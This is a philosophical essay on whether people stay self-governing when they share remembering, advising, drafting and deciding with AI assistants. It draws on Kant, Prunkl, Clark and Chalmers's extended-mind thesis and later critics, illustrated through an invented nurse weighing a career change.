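# Human autonomy when thinking is shared with AI

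## Autonomy, agency and the ways of sharing thought with an AI

People are autonomous when they govern their own lives, acting on motives, reasons and values that are their own. Philosophers have long argued about what that takes, and the question is now also a practical one because people do a good deal of their remembering, reasoning and deciding with AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that converse in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, about 6%, a classifier found people asking what they themselves should do in their personal lives, not counting requests for general information or opinion.

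The same reliance can look like a loss of self-government or a means to it, even in a matter as small as diet. Kant's 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?* lists a physician who prescribes one's diet among comfortable guardians, along with a book that replaces one's own thinking and a pastor who acts as one's conscience. Kant called life under such guardians nonage, the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Nonage is self-imposed when people have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. It also perpetuates itself, because people who never try to think unaided become unable to.

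The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also mentions nutrition in *General comment no. 5* (2017), on the right to live independently, but this text has the opposite tendency. It includes nutrition among the many parts of life in which a disabled person should have choice and control, with personal assistance as a means to that control. The Committee explains that independence is more than the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. Someone whose assistant cooks, writes and carries for them may be fully in charge of their life.

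Kant and the Committee do not strictly contradict each other, because Kant criticizes people who stop judging, while the Committee describes people who judge but need help acting on their judgments. It is often hard to tell which description fits someone using an AI assistant, because one conversation can range from looking up a calorie count to deciding how someone ought to live.

### What autonomy is and what it is not

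The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions specify when a desire or value counts as the person's own. Someone who reasons very well from values that a cult implanted has competence without authenticity. What makes a value one's own is the most disputed part of the subject. Procedural accounts base the answer on the person's reflection, while relational accounts also include their dealings with other people. Questions about jobs, friendships and diets concern personal autonomy, which a person can have or lack in any part of life. Kant's technical notion of autonomy, giving oneself the moral law, is narrower.

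Agency is the capacity to act intentionally and effectively. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, defines it as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". A person can have this capacity and still not be self-governing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that anyone who acts must treat their own judgment about what to do as authoritative, even if they judge only that they should follow someone else's advice, because nobody else can initiate the action. But this authority amounts to self-government only in form, like the authority of a president who signs whatever the army demands.

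A user who follows an AI's recommendation has, in a sense, always decided to follow it, but this does not show whether they acted autonomously. Everybody acts under influences they did not choose, and it is hard to say which of these undermine self-government and which merely contribute to it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction are extreme cases but disagree about why.

Liberty concerns what a person is able to do, which depends on whether constraints stand in the way and, on some conceptions, whether the person has the resources to act on their desires. Autonomy concerns the desires themselves. A prisoner may want what they would want on calm reflection but be unable to get it, while a shopper with every option open may be acting on a craving that an advertiser produced. Some philosophers use "positive freedom" to mean much the same thing as autonomy.

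Of the ideas mistaken for autonomy, self-sufficiency has the longest history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Plato and Aristotle both tied the human ideal to not depending on others, and the twentieth-century psychologists Abraham Maslow and Carl Rogers still described the most developed person that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminist philosophers objected that this picture of the self-made man cuts people off from the relationships in which they live, and they doubted that self-sufficiency was worth promoting at all. Many of them rejected self-sufficiency but kept autonomy as an ideal. If they were right to do so, depending on an AI does not by itself show that a person is less self-governing.

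It also matters how much autonomy someone is said to lack. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. It protects people from paternalism, so any plausible account has to grant it to most adults, and heavy use of an AI assistant would hardly remove it. Ideal autonomy is full authenticity without any manipulation, which few people reach, if any. The serious claims about AI concern degrees of autonomy between these two.

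### Authenticity, agency and the act of delegating

Guidelines on AI regularly promise to protect human autonomy but differ on what threatens it. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Carina Prunkl (2023) responds by separating two dimensions of autonomy. Autonomy-as-authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and values be their own and not the product of manipulative or distorting influences. Autonomy-as-agency requires that a person be able, in practice, to make choices, act on them and take charge of important parts of their life. Agency in this sense is broader than the ability to act, because it includes the freedoms and worthwhile options that a person's circumstances offer.

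AI can strengthen or weaken either authenticity or agency. Personalised manipulative content damages authenticity, while a system that helps a doctor notice a bias can strengthen the doctor's authenticity. An automated loan refusal reduces agency but not authenticity, because the applicant still wants the same thing and has fewer ways to get it. These harms need different remedies, since a ban on manipulation would not help the loan applicant.

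In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, Prunkl argues that delegating a task does not reduce autonomy so long as the delegation is voluntary and rests on informed consent. The argument starts from an example without AI and is then applied to AI almost unchanged. Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. Nobody forces her to ask him or to eat what he buys. Prunkl also considers the possibility that Sarah had no time and no alternative, and responds that people already depend on fire, electricity and one another, so hardly anyone would count as autonomous if autonomy meant independence. Prunkl therefore asks whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible.

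*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, defines the risk of losing human agency and autonomy to include delegating key decisions to AI systems. It lists disempowerment and weakened thinking as possible results. On that definition, delegating a key decision is itself a hazard, whereas for Prunkl something further has to go wrong, such as missing consent or lost options. Part of this difference comes from the examples, because groceries are not a key decision. Even so, Prunkl's principle seems the better starting point, since people have always let doctors and lawyers decide important matters and still run their own lives. But Sarah's case is an easy one, because she delegates once, knows what shopping involves, and could take the task back next week.

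The word "autonomous" causes a separate confusion when people apply it to machines. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. An AI agent here is a system that acts by itself towards a goal someone gave it. By this definition, a program that runs calculations in the background all day is highly autonomous, though it can do almost nothing else, while a far more capable agent that asks before every step has little autonomy. This kind of autonomy doesn't require having values of one's own, so a machine can have it without its user having lost any autonomy. An unsupervised system can still harm its user, and Prunkl argues that whether it does depends on its design, use and setting.

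### One choice and the course of a life

Philosophers distinguish local autonomy, which concerns a single decision, desire or habit, from global autonomy, which concerns a person's life over time. Addicted smokers are the standard example, because they run their own lives but cannot control their smoking.

The two can also separate in the other direction, which matters more for AI. Suppose Sarah hands over her shopping, then her calendar, then her correspondence, and each choice is sensible and passes the local test. Ten years later she may still have little say in how her days go. The philosopher Marina Oshana would deny that she is autonomous if she no longer has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that set the direction of her life.

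Critics reply that Oshana's standard is not neutral between ways of living. If it counts people as non-autonomous even when they freely and without manipulation enter an arrangement in which others decide most things, it seems to reserve the word "autonomous" for lives its proponents approve of. The objection has force against any rule that relying on AI heavily enough must be a loss, whatever the user thinks of it. It has less force against the observation that a series of reasonable choices can lead to a result nobody chose.

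### Five ways of sharing thought

Engineers faced a version of this question when they automated aircraft and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Conversational AI needs a slightly different list, with writing as a separate function, which is the most common work task reported in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

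| Way of sharing | What the AI does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Keeps information and returns it | Chooses what to record, when to look and what to make of it |
| Advising | Finds, compares or ranks options and offers reasons | Weighs the advice and chooses |
| Drafting | Composes a message, plan or program | Sets the purpose, checks and changes the draft, releases it |
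| Deciding | Settles the question | Frames the question and its limits, accepts or overturns the result |
| Acting | Carries a decision out in the world | Gives permission, then approves steps, watches or finds out later |

The AI's control increases only roughly in this order. Storing seems the most harmless, but philosophers have argued for decades over whether the notebook of Otto, an imagined man with memory loss, is part of his mind. Deciding and acting can also be split between the person and the AI. A person can choose a ticket and have the AI book it, or book a ticket that the AI chose.

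How often someone uses AI reveals little about which of these is happening. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) compares two people who each use an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the core of an argument. Company statistics don't clearly separate these uses either. In 2025 OpenAI classed 49% of ChatGPT messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) adds that at work, people are over twice as likely as they are elsewhere to have ChatGPT carry out a task or produce something. OpenAI counts a message as "doing" whenever the user wants an output or a task performed, so a tidied paragraph and a delegated decision fall into the same category.

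Mental effort is also a poor guide to how much authority a user has handed over. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) separates the decision authority a user delegates from the processing left to the user, so someone who delegates nothing may still work hard to follow an explanation of unfamiliar material. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the choice to use an AI-written draft does not by itself establish control over the action the text performs. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, some users appear to follow complete AI-written scripts word for word in value-laden personal decisions. The AI's role in these cases is nominally drafting, but it may have made the decision.

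Feng and colleagues distinguish five degrees to which an AI agent can act on its own, each named for the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback on a plan that the agent makes and carries out. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval, and may start approving requests without reading them. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

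People treat these arrangements differently. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 adults in the US and UK three AI advisors' replies to everyday dilemmas, then asked which advisors, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants refused all three in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting a message and 38% about letting the AI act. The gap between consulting and acting is the firmest result because both questions concerned the same six tasks, while the drafting questions involved different situations. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may hand over more when a real assistant saves them time.

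### Why alignment needs an answer

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. A common method trains a model on people's preferences between its possible outputs. This rewards answers that people like, but it doesn't address how those answers affect them over time. If a student asks for a finished essay, an assistant that writes it follows the instruction, but it may also do the thinking through which the student would have formed a view. Insisting on questions first would protect that thinking but override the student's request. *HumanAgencyBench* reports low to moderate support for agency across the assistants it tested, and suggests that such support is in tension with training assistants to follow instructions. It also notes that some users may prefer the assistants that score worse.

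An advisor can match someone's values by reaching the conclusion they favour or by reasoning from what they care about. Park and colleagues give the example of a parent who puts family first and asks whether to take a promotion. One advisor says no, because being present is how you care for children. Another also says no, because refusing keeps you free for a bigger offer. A third says yes, because the money will look after the family. When asked whom they would consult, participants chose an advisor who shared their values but recommended the opposite decision in 40% of cases, one who matched on both in 31%, and one who matched only on the decision in 29%. When they moved to new tasks, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from advisors who shared only their values towards those who matched on both. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from a values questionnaire,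 so some participants may have agreed with the advice classed as opposite. Still, a developer who wants an assistant to respect a user's values has to know which kind of match that requires.

### Nadia's assistant

Career questions make up 26% of the personal guidance conversations in Anthropic's sample, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Nadia, an invented nurse, is making a career decision after eleven years on a surgical ward. She is considering a management job at her hospital that would bring better pay and regular hours but take her away from patients.

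For two years she has dictated notes to an AI assistant after her shifts: what went well, what wore her out, what she and her partner said about money, and a senior colleague's remark that she would make a good manager. She rarely rereads them. When she wants to know what she thought last spring, she asks the assistant, which answers from the notes.

Nadia now asks the assistant to rank three options: applying for the post, staying where she is, or looking for a specialist clinical job. The assistant proposes criteria from her notes, weights each one and ranks the options, giving reasons. Nadia can change the weights or ask for the case against the top option.

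The assistant also drafts Nadia's messages, including a letter of application, a question to the hiring manager and a reply to a friend who thinks she belongs on the ward. She rewrites some and leaves others as they are. The assistant has access to her email and calendar, so it can also send the messages. Nadia can require it to get her approval each time, or give it a standing instruction to answer within limits she sets. Under a standing instruction, it also settles small matters, such as which interview slot to accept. She can withdraw this permission at any time, but she cannot recall a message once it is sent.

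## When an AI system counts as part of a person's mind

Nadia's notes may be a record she consults, like a library book, or a part of her own memory stored on a company's servers. Philosophers have taken the second possibility seriously since Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) for extended cognition, the thesis that ordinary objects can be literal parts of a person's thinking. If the notes are part of Nadia's mind, she is remembering when she asks her assistant what she thought last spring; otherwise, she is relying on a record outside it.

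### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. They imagine three people deciding whether a shape will fit. The first rotates the shape in imagination, the second presses a button that rotates it on the screen, and the third, some time in the future, uses a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. Using the implant seems to be thinking just as much as using the imagination is. Yet the implant performs the same operation as the button and differs only in being inside the skull. Excluding the button for that reason alone assumes that thinking can't extend outside the skull, which is the point in dispute.

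The argument draws on research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found evidence that real players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to get it into position. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. They calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button.

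Clark and Chalmers derive from these cases what philosophers now call the parity principle: if something outside a person's head does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside, it is part of that person's thinking. The person and the object form a coupled system, in which each acts on the other, they govern behaviour together, and removing the object lowers performance much as losing part of the brain would.

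Clark and Chalmers add another story for sceptics who accept this about rotating shapes but insist that beliefs are in the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

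A common reply is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum's location when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" in *Memento's Revenge*, and answers that nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed her memory contained the address and then consulted it. Otto uses his notebook with as little thought as Inga gives her memory, so an extra belief about the notebook explains nothing. Clark and Chalmers find other differences between Otto and Inga equally shallow. For example, Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memory by drinking too much.

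Four features make the notebook a good candidate for being part of Otto's mind. It is constantly available, and Otto rarely acts on matters it covers without checking it. He can easily access the information in it. He automatically endorses what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers call past endorsement an arguable requirement, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception without ever endorsing them.

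Clark and Chalmers also accept that some cases have no definite answer. If someone often forgets to check their personal organiser, it is less clearly part of their beliefs than Otto's notebook is part of his. Other people can in principle count as part of someone's mind, such as a partner on whom the person depends unusually heavily, or a waiter who remembers a regular's favourite meals.

### Part of the mind or an aid to it

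In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark and others of inferring that an object is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. Their opening joke illustrates this inference with a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. The inference is bad. In a game of chess, the board and pieces are part of the game, while the pizza that keeps the players going only helps to cause it.

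The chess example comes from *Cognitive Spread*, in which the philosophers Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher reject the accusation. They point out that coupling is only one step in the argument. Otto's notebook counts because coupling lets it do the same job as a memory, which everyone already accepts as part of a mind. The pencil in the joke does no such job, because the mathematician has already worked out the sum and uses the pencil only to record it. But when someone multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, where the digits stand on the page is part of how that person reaches the answer.

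Adams and Maher concede that coupling is not enough. A bungee jumper and the cord form a tightly coupled system, but nobody thinks the jumper's mind extends along the cord. They propose that a coupled system must, as a whole, take responsibility for what its states mean, though they admit this is controversial. Their reply therefore answers the charge of fallacy but makes the argument depend entirely on the claim that the notebook and a memory do the same job.

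Critics of that claim point to differences between marks on paper and states of the brain. Adams and Aizawa argue that words in a notebook have meaning only by convention, whereas thoughts have meaning without anybody's agreement. Clark replies that a person can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. The meaning of the overlap is conventional, yet picturing it is surely thinking. The example removes one reason for denying that notebooks can be parts of minds, though it doesn't prove that they are.

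Human memory also has quirks that a notebook lacks. People recall the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, and they remember connections they worked out themselves better than connections someone gave them. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, traces the objection based on these differences to the philosopher Robert Rupert and to Adams and Aizawa, and answers that it misreads the parity principle. The principle requires treating a process the same wherever it happens, but an outer process doesn't have to copy the quirks of human brains. Some differences must still matter, because a device that could not store information and retrieve it to suit the situation would not be a memory. Wheeler wants a scientific theory to determine which differences count, while Clark relies on our ordinary sense of what belongs to thinking. Neither approach yet provides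 a test that we could simply apply to an AI assistant.

Rupert's alternative is embedded cognition, on which Otto does all the thinking himself, with a great deal of help from his notebook. On both views, people depend heavily on their surroundings. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, the views differ on whether any of those surroundings are literally part of the person's mind. The embedded view is simpler because it is consistent with every measurement of Tetris players without changing where the mind ends. Experiments on how people use notebooks seem unlikely to decide between the views, because both predict the same behaviour.

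In *Overcoming Deadlock* (2019), the philosopher Karina Vold tries to break this tie by arguing that there are scientific and ethical reasons to prefer the extended view. The ethical reasons raise a difficulty because, even if people would benefit from our treating their notebooks as parts of them, that would not show that the notebooks are parts of them. A supporter could respond that "mind" is partly a practical concept and that its boundary should follow our purposes. This response is reasonable, but it makes the original claim less bold.

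### Gertler's narrower mind

In *The Narrow Mind*, Brie Gertler accepts that the notebook and Otto's stored memories have the same status, but concludes that neither is strictly part of the mind. She argues that only what a person is thinking, feeling or wanting at the moment belongs to the mind in the full sense, and that stored beliefs are mental only because they can become or influence such thoughts.

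One of her arguments is that the notebook explains why Otto goes to 53rd Street only through the thought he has when he reads it. If he misread his own handwriting, he would act on the misreading, whatever was on the page. She also argues that if Otto shared one notebook with a twin brother, Ingo, and each trusted the other's entries as much as his own, they would have the very same beliefs, in the way that two people can own the same car. Neither would then have the special access to his own mind that people normally seem to have.

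In another of Gertler's cases, a demon controls Elsa's thoughts. The demon is always at work, Elsa receives its messages without effort, and she cannot help believing them. She once willingly gave the demon control, thinking it virtuous, so the case arguably meets even the condition of past endorsement. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the demon seems to be part of Elsa's mind. Yet if Elsa wondered whether a demon was controlling her thoughts, she would be wondering about something outside herself.

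Gertler's view implies that Inga, while she is thinking about lunch, does not, strictly speaking, believe anything about the museum. Clark and Chalmers call that position extreme, though they grant that it may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief. It would also be an awkward basis for an account of self-government, which depends on convictions that people keep while thinking about other things. But Elsa's case is a problem even for those who reject Gertler's solution. The four conditions test whether information works like a belief, and information from a source with purposes of its own can pass that test. Otto's case does not raise this problem because a notebook has no purposes of its own.

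### When outer parts do not resemble inner ones

Objections based on the peculiarities of human memory lose their force if the external parts of a mind need not resemble the internal ones. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "second wave" of theorists who took this view. On their complementarity accounts, a tool can be part of someone's thinking because it does something the brain does badly. Paper helps with long multiplication because digits on a page stay where the writer put them. Clark and Chalmers had already described language as complementing inner thought rather than mirroring it.

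Without resemblance as the test, theorists need another way to distinguish tools that are part of a person's mind from tools that only aid it, and they look at how closely the person and the tool fit together. The philosopher Richard Heersmink lists several dimensions of fit, including how reliable and durable the tool is, how much the person trusts it, how information flows between them, how well the tool suits that particular person, and how much using it changes the person. A tool can rate highly on some of these and poorly on others.

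Complementarity suits AI better than the parity principle does. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) note in *AI Extenders* that the argument from parity fails when a tool gives people an ability that no brain has, because there is no inner process to compare it with. Complementarity covers such cases, but it also makes the boundary of the mind less clear. If the fit between person and tool comes in degrees and along several dimensions, an assistant will often be part of someone's mind to some extent and for a particular task.

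### Four conditions and four devices

Otto's conditions are still the most definite test available, at least for stored beliefs. The table applies them to his paper notebook, a search engine, a chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations, and an assistant whose long-term memory lets it use material from earlier conversations.

| Device | Constant availability | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
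|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper notebook | Yes, if the owner carries it and habitually checks it | Yes | Yes | Yes, the owner wrote it down for that reason |
| Search engine | Usually, on a phone | Usually, though some answers take several searches | Usually not | No, other people wrote the pages |
| Chatbot without memory | Usually, on a phone | Yes | Depends on the user | No, the text is new |
| Assistant with long-term memory | Depends on the user's habits | Yes, but the assistant selects what to return | Depends on the user and the kind of answer | Yes for what the user recorded, no for what the assistant adds |

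Some of these entries concern the device and others the user. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, draws a similar line when it applies Otto's conditions to an agent's own store. It treats being present and quick to reach as properties of the store itself, whereas routine consultation and endorsement of its contents depend on how the larger system uses it. For people, this means that the same assistant could be part of one user's mind and only a reference for another.

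In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their conditions for being part of a person's mind, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Phones have since made the availability and access conditions much easier to meet. But when Clark restated the conditions, he still excluded Google on a mobile device because it did not meet the endorsement condition, since people do not accept its results as they would a clear memory.

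*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws the same conclusion about language models, the systems behind chatbots. It argues that people should not automatically endorse the models' output, so a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". This is good advice about using chatbots, but the condition of automatic endorsement concerns what people do, not what they should do. A user who believes every answer meets it better than one who checks. By this test, a chatbot is therefore more fully part of the mind of the person who uses it worse, which is another reason not to treat passing the test as an achievement.

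Otto also consults his notebook on his own initiative, whereas an assistant may act before its user turns to it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, noticed this difference by building a chatbot that answers in the style of Andy Clark. They divided 58 of his publications into short passages. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to a language model with the question. Like Otto, the model relies on an external store. *ChatGPT, extended* nevertheless denies that the model is an extended system, because the app fetches the passages and the model only receives them. This is the lead author's view, and the co-authors do not all agree on how much the difference matters.

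Their question was about the model's own cognition, but it also applies to a user's. An assistant with long-term memory picks out old notes as relevant and may bring them up unasked. Smart and colleagues suggest that a helper who looked things up at Otto's request, or who anticipated what he needed, might still belong to his extended system. Smart homes are a harder case, because they learn about their occupants and act in the background unasked. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) find that the classical conditions suit such homes poorly. An assistant that brings up old notes unasked falls somewhere between Otto's notebook and a smart home.

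This also applies to users whose memories are intact. Smart and colleagues imagine Inga using a notebook to find an address she could recall herself, and see no reason why having that choice should disqualify the notebook. Looking up the entry and then ignoring it would disqualify it.

### Why new text fails past endorsement

The address was in Otto's notebook because he had accepted it and written it down. A chatbot composes the sentences of its answer after the user asks, so the user cannot have endorsed them earlier. This is true even when every fact in the answer comes from the user's own notes, because endorsing a set of facts does not mean endorsing every conclusion someone else draws from them, especially when the facts support more than one.

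As Clark and Chalmers state the condition, the person must have endorsed the information itself. Deciding in advance to trust whatever an assistant produces does not meet it, because trusting a source in general is more like hiring an adviser than writing an address in a notebook. Gertler interprets the condition more broadly and counts such advance trust as endorsement. She lets Elsa give the demon a free hand, while acknowledging that Elsa may never have endorsed the particular beliefs it gives her.

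Clark and Chalmers were themselves unsure whether belief requires past endorsement, so a defender might drop that requirement. Text that a chatbot has just generated would still make a poor stored belief. Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto believed the address before he looked it up, and that claim needs an entry for the belief to consist in. Before a user asks a chatbot which job to take, there is no entry, only the chatbot's capacity to produce an answer, which may vary with the wording of the question. People have similar capacities. Someone who has never wondered whether Mozart owned a telephone will say at once that he didn't, and it is debatable whether they believed it all along. An answer that the chatbot would give under any wording might come close to that, but a career recommendation usually won't.

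All of this concerns beliefs. Clark and Chalmers count the Tetris button as part of the player's thinking because of what it contributes during play, even though it stores nothing and nobody endorses its results beforehand. Text that an AI system has just generated could be part of someone's thinking in the same way.

### AI extenders and midtended cognition

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. He thinks people should remember this as collaboration with AI becomes normal, and that it should change how they think about the technology's threats and promises. His argument is a good response to the assumption that AI is intruding on minds that were previously self-contained. It does not settle whether any particular exchange with a chatbot is part of someone's thinking,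 since people could naturally build hybrid systems and still use many tools that never become part of one.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold are more specific. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the person, physical or virtual, that works closely enough with them to enable or improve their thinking, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is absent. A drug that sharpens attention is not an extender, because it acts inside the brain. A learned rule of thumb is not one either, because the person keeps it. A tool still counts if losing it leaves the person worse off than before they had it, because an ability has withered. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses machine learning or other AI techniques.

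Hernández-Orallo and Vold illustrate the idea with translation. A person can send a whole novel to a program and receive it back in another language, which is outsourcing. A person can also study the program's translations until they have learned its methods and no longer need it. Or they can work with the program, dividing up the passages and correcting sentences that make no sense. Someone who knows a little of both languages may then produce a better translation than they or the program could alone. They write this last arrangement as A[E], a person A extended by a tool E, to distinguish it from the partnership A + E.

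They consider it crucial that the tool lacks autonomy, meaning that it does not carry out tasks independently. Otherwise they would call the arrangement a collaboration. Many current assistants would not meet this condition, because they can plan and complete a task without further help. Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reject this restriction, along with the assumption that extension always improves a person's thinking. They seem clearly right that it does not always do so. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and who on their view has a false belief, partly in the notebook, that would send him to the wrong place. As for autonomy, it seems better to classify uses than products, because the same assistant may suggest a word at one moment and book a flight by itself at the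 next.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think generative AI needs a further category. In the standard examples of extended cognition, only the person comes up with ideas. Clay affects a pot's shape by resisting the potter's hands, but it doesn't generate ideas for the pot. Generative AI also suggests ideas, and it can do so while the person is still working out what they want.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended cognition" for cases where a generative system's contributions become part of how someone intentionally produces a thing, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. The name places the process between intention, which comes from within, and extension, which brings in outside material. The system helps form the intention as well as carry it out. Their opening example is a conversation at a conference. A speaker calls a philosopher inspiring,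 starts to say that his writing is too something, and cannot find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker takes the word and finishes the sentence. The speaker did hold that opinion, but the colleague helped put it into words.

Whether this happens depends on what they call depth, the scale at which the contributions combine. At the shallow end, people exchange finished pieces such as a whole email or image. Further down come words, then letters and small movements, and at the bottom signals in the brain. Width is a separate measure of how much context the system uses, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read. In most exchanges with chatbots, the user sends a prompt and receives a finished reply. These exchanges are shallow however wide they are, so they count as conversation. Code completion, which offers programmers the next few words as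 they type, comes much closer to midtention. People can also do this for one another, as jazz musicians do when they improvise together.

The proposal identifies something that Otto's case leaves out, but its reliance on a sense of authorship is a weakness. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that someone may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, or because they trust the system, feel lazy, or fear that their own work would be worse. The person could feel like the author in any of these cases. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's movements so smoothly that the player notices no interruption. Smoothness was a sign of good integration when tools were passive, but here it can hide the racket's role in shaping the stroke.

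### Nadia's notes and her ranking

Nadia dictated her notes because she thought them true, so they meet the condition of past endorsement. They are easy to access, since she only has to ask. She probably accepts a report of her own words about as readily as she would a clear memory. Whether the notes meet the condition of constant availability is less certain, because that requires a habit of checking them. If she makes most decisions about work without consulting them, they resemble a neglected organiser. If she always consults them before a decision about her career, they plausibly count as part of her memory on that subject.

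The role the notes play in her thinking depends on exactly what she endorsed. When she recorded her colleague's remark that she would make a good manager, she accepted that the colleague had said it, but perhaps not that it was true. A note that night shifts exhausted her last March preserves a belief about that month, not necessarily about night shifts today. The notes can therefore extend her memory of what she has thought and felt without determining what she thinks now.

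How the assistant answers also matters. If it reads an entry back to Nadia, it does much what Otto's notebook does. If it condenses forty entries into the statement that she has been tired of the ward since spring, that statement is new, though it is based entirely on what she recorded. She may recognise it as true now, but she had not endorsed it before. Someone who favours embedded cognition would treat both answers as evidence for Nadia to use in her own thinking. On Gertler's view, even what she remembers unaided is not strictly part of her mind until she thinks of it.

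The ranking of her three options fails the test of past endorsement, because the assistant chose the criteria, weights and order after she asked. If she examines the reasons before accepting them, which is better for her, the ranking also fails the test of automatic endorsement. So the ranking is not a belief she already held in external form, even though the assistant based it on her notes.

It could still become part of how she thinks the decision through. Suppose she gives more weight to time with patients, sees the specialist clinical job move to the top, notices that she is relieved, and tests whether a larger pay difference would change her mind. She and the assistant are then working much as the translator and the program did. If she only asks once and reads the top result, she has outsourced the comparison. Neither case is midtended cognition in Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's sense,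 because the assistant delivers each ranking complete. An assistant that completed her sentences as she wrote her application letter could be an example. If she decides that she wants the clinical job most and dictates a note giving her reasons, that note will have the same kind of history as the address in Otto's notebook.

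## Whether a person whose mind extends into an AI is still self-governing

A smoker's craving is part of his mind on any account of where the mind ends, but it can still lead him to smoke after he has decided to quit. Phobias, delusions and convictions planted by somebody else are also parts of people's minds, and people who act on them are often not governing themselves. So even if Nadia's notes have become part of her memory, it remains open whether she is self-governing when she acts on them.

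Things outside a person's head can also support self-government. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine a system that learns which friends and places weaken a smoker's self-control. It could warn him before he meets those friends, or suggest a walk that avoids the places where he used to smoke. They draw on the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that changing an addict's surroundings can help when willpower runs out. If the smoker wants to quit, the craving in his head reduces his control over his life and the warning on his phone increases it, whether or not the phone counts as part of his mind.

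### Whether the agent extends with the mind

Clark and Chalmers thought that if Otto's beliefs extend into his notebook, Otto himself does too, so the notebook would be part of the agent who acts. Whether that is right depends on what an agent is. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) compares two accounts of agency that lead to opposite conclusions.

On the most common account in the philosophy of action, agents act on intentions, weigh reasons and understand their own motives. To earn praise or blame for an action, they must also have a sense of being the one who acts. In a system made of a person and a tool, only the person is conscious and able to reflect. Tomczyk concludes that intention and responsibility stay with the person no matter how much of the remembering or calculating happens in the tool, so a mind can extend into a tool without the agent extending too.

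Suppose Otto commits a robbery and remembers it only because he wrote it down. If the robber was Otto together with his notebook, a judge who sentenced Otto alone would punish only part of the culprit. Tomczyk finds this hard to accept, since Otto is the one who was aware of what he was doing. But an awkward consequence is only a reason to look for an argument against counting the notebook as part of the robber. The argument is that the notebook isn't conscious, so it has no point of view from which to intend anything.

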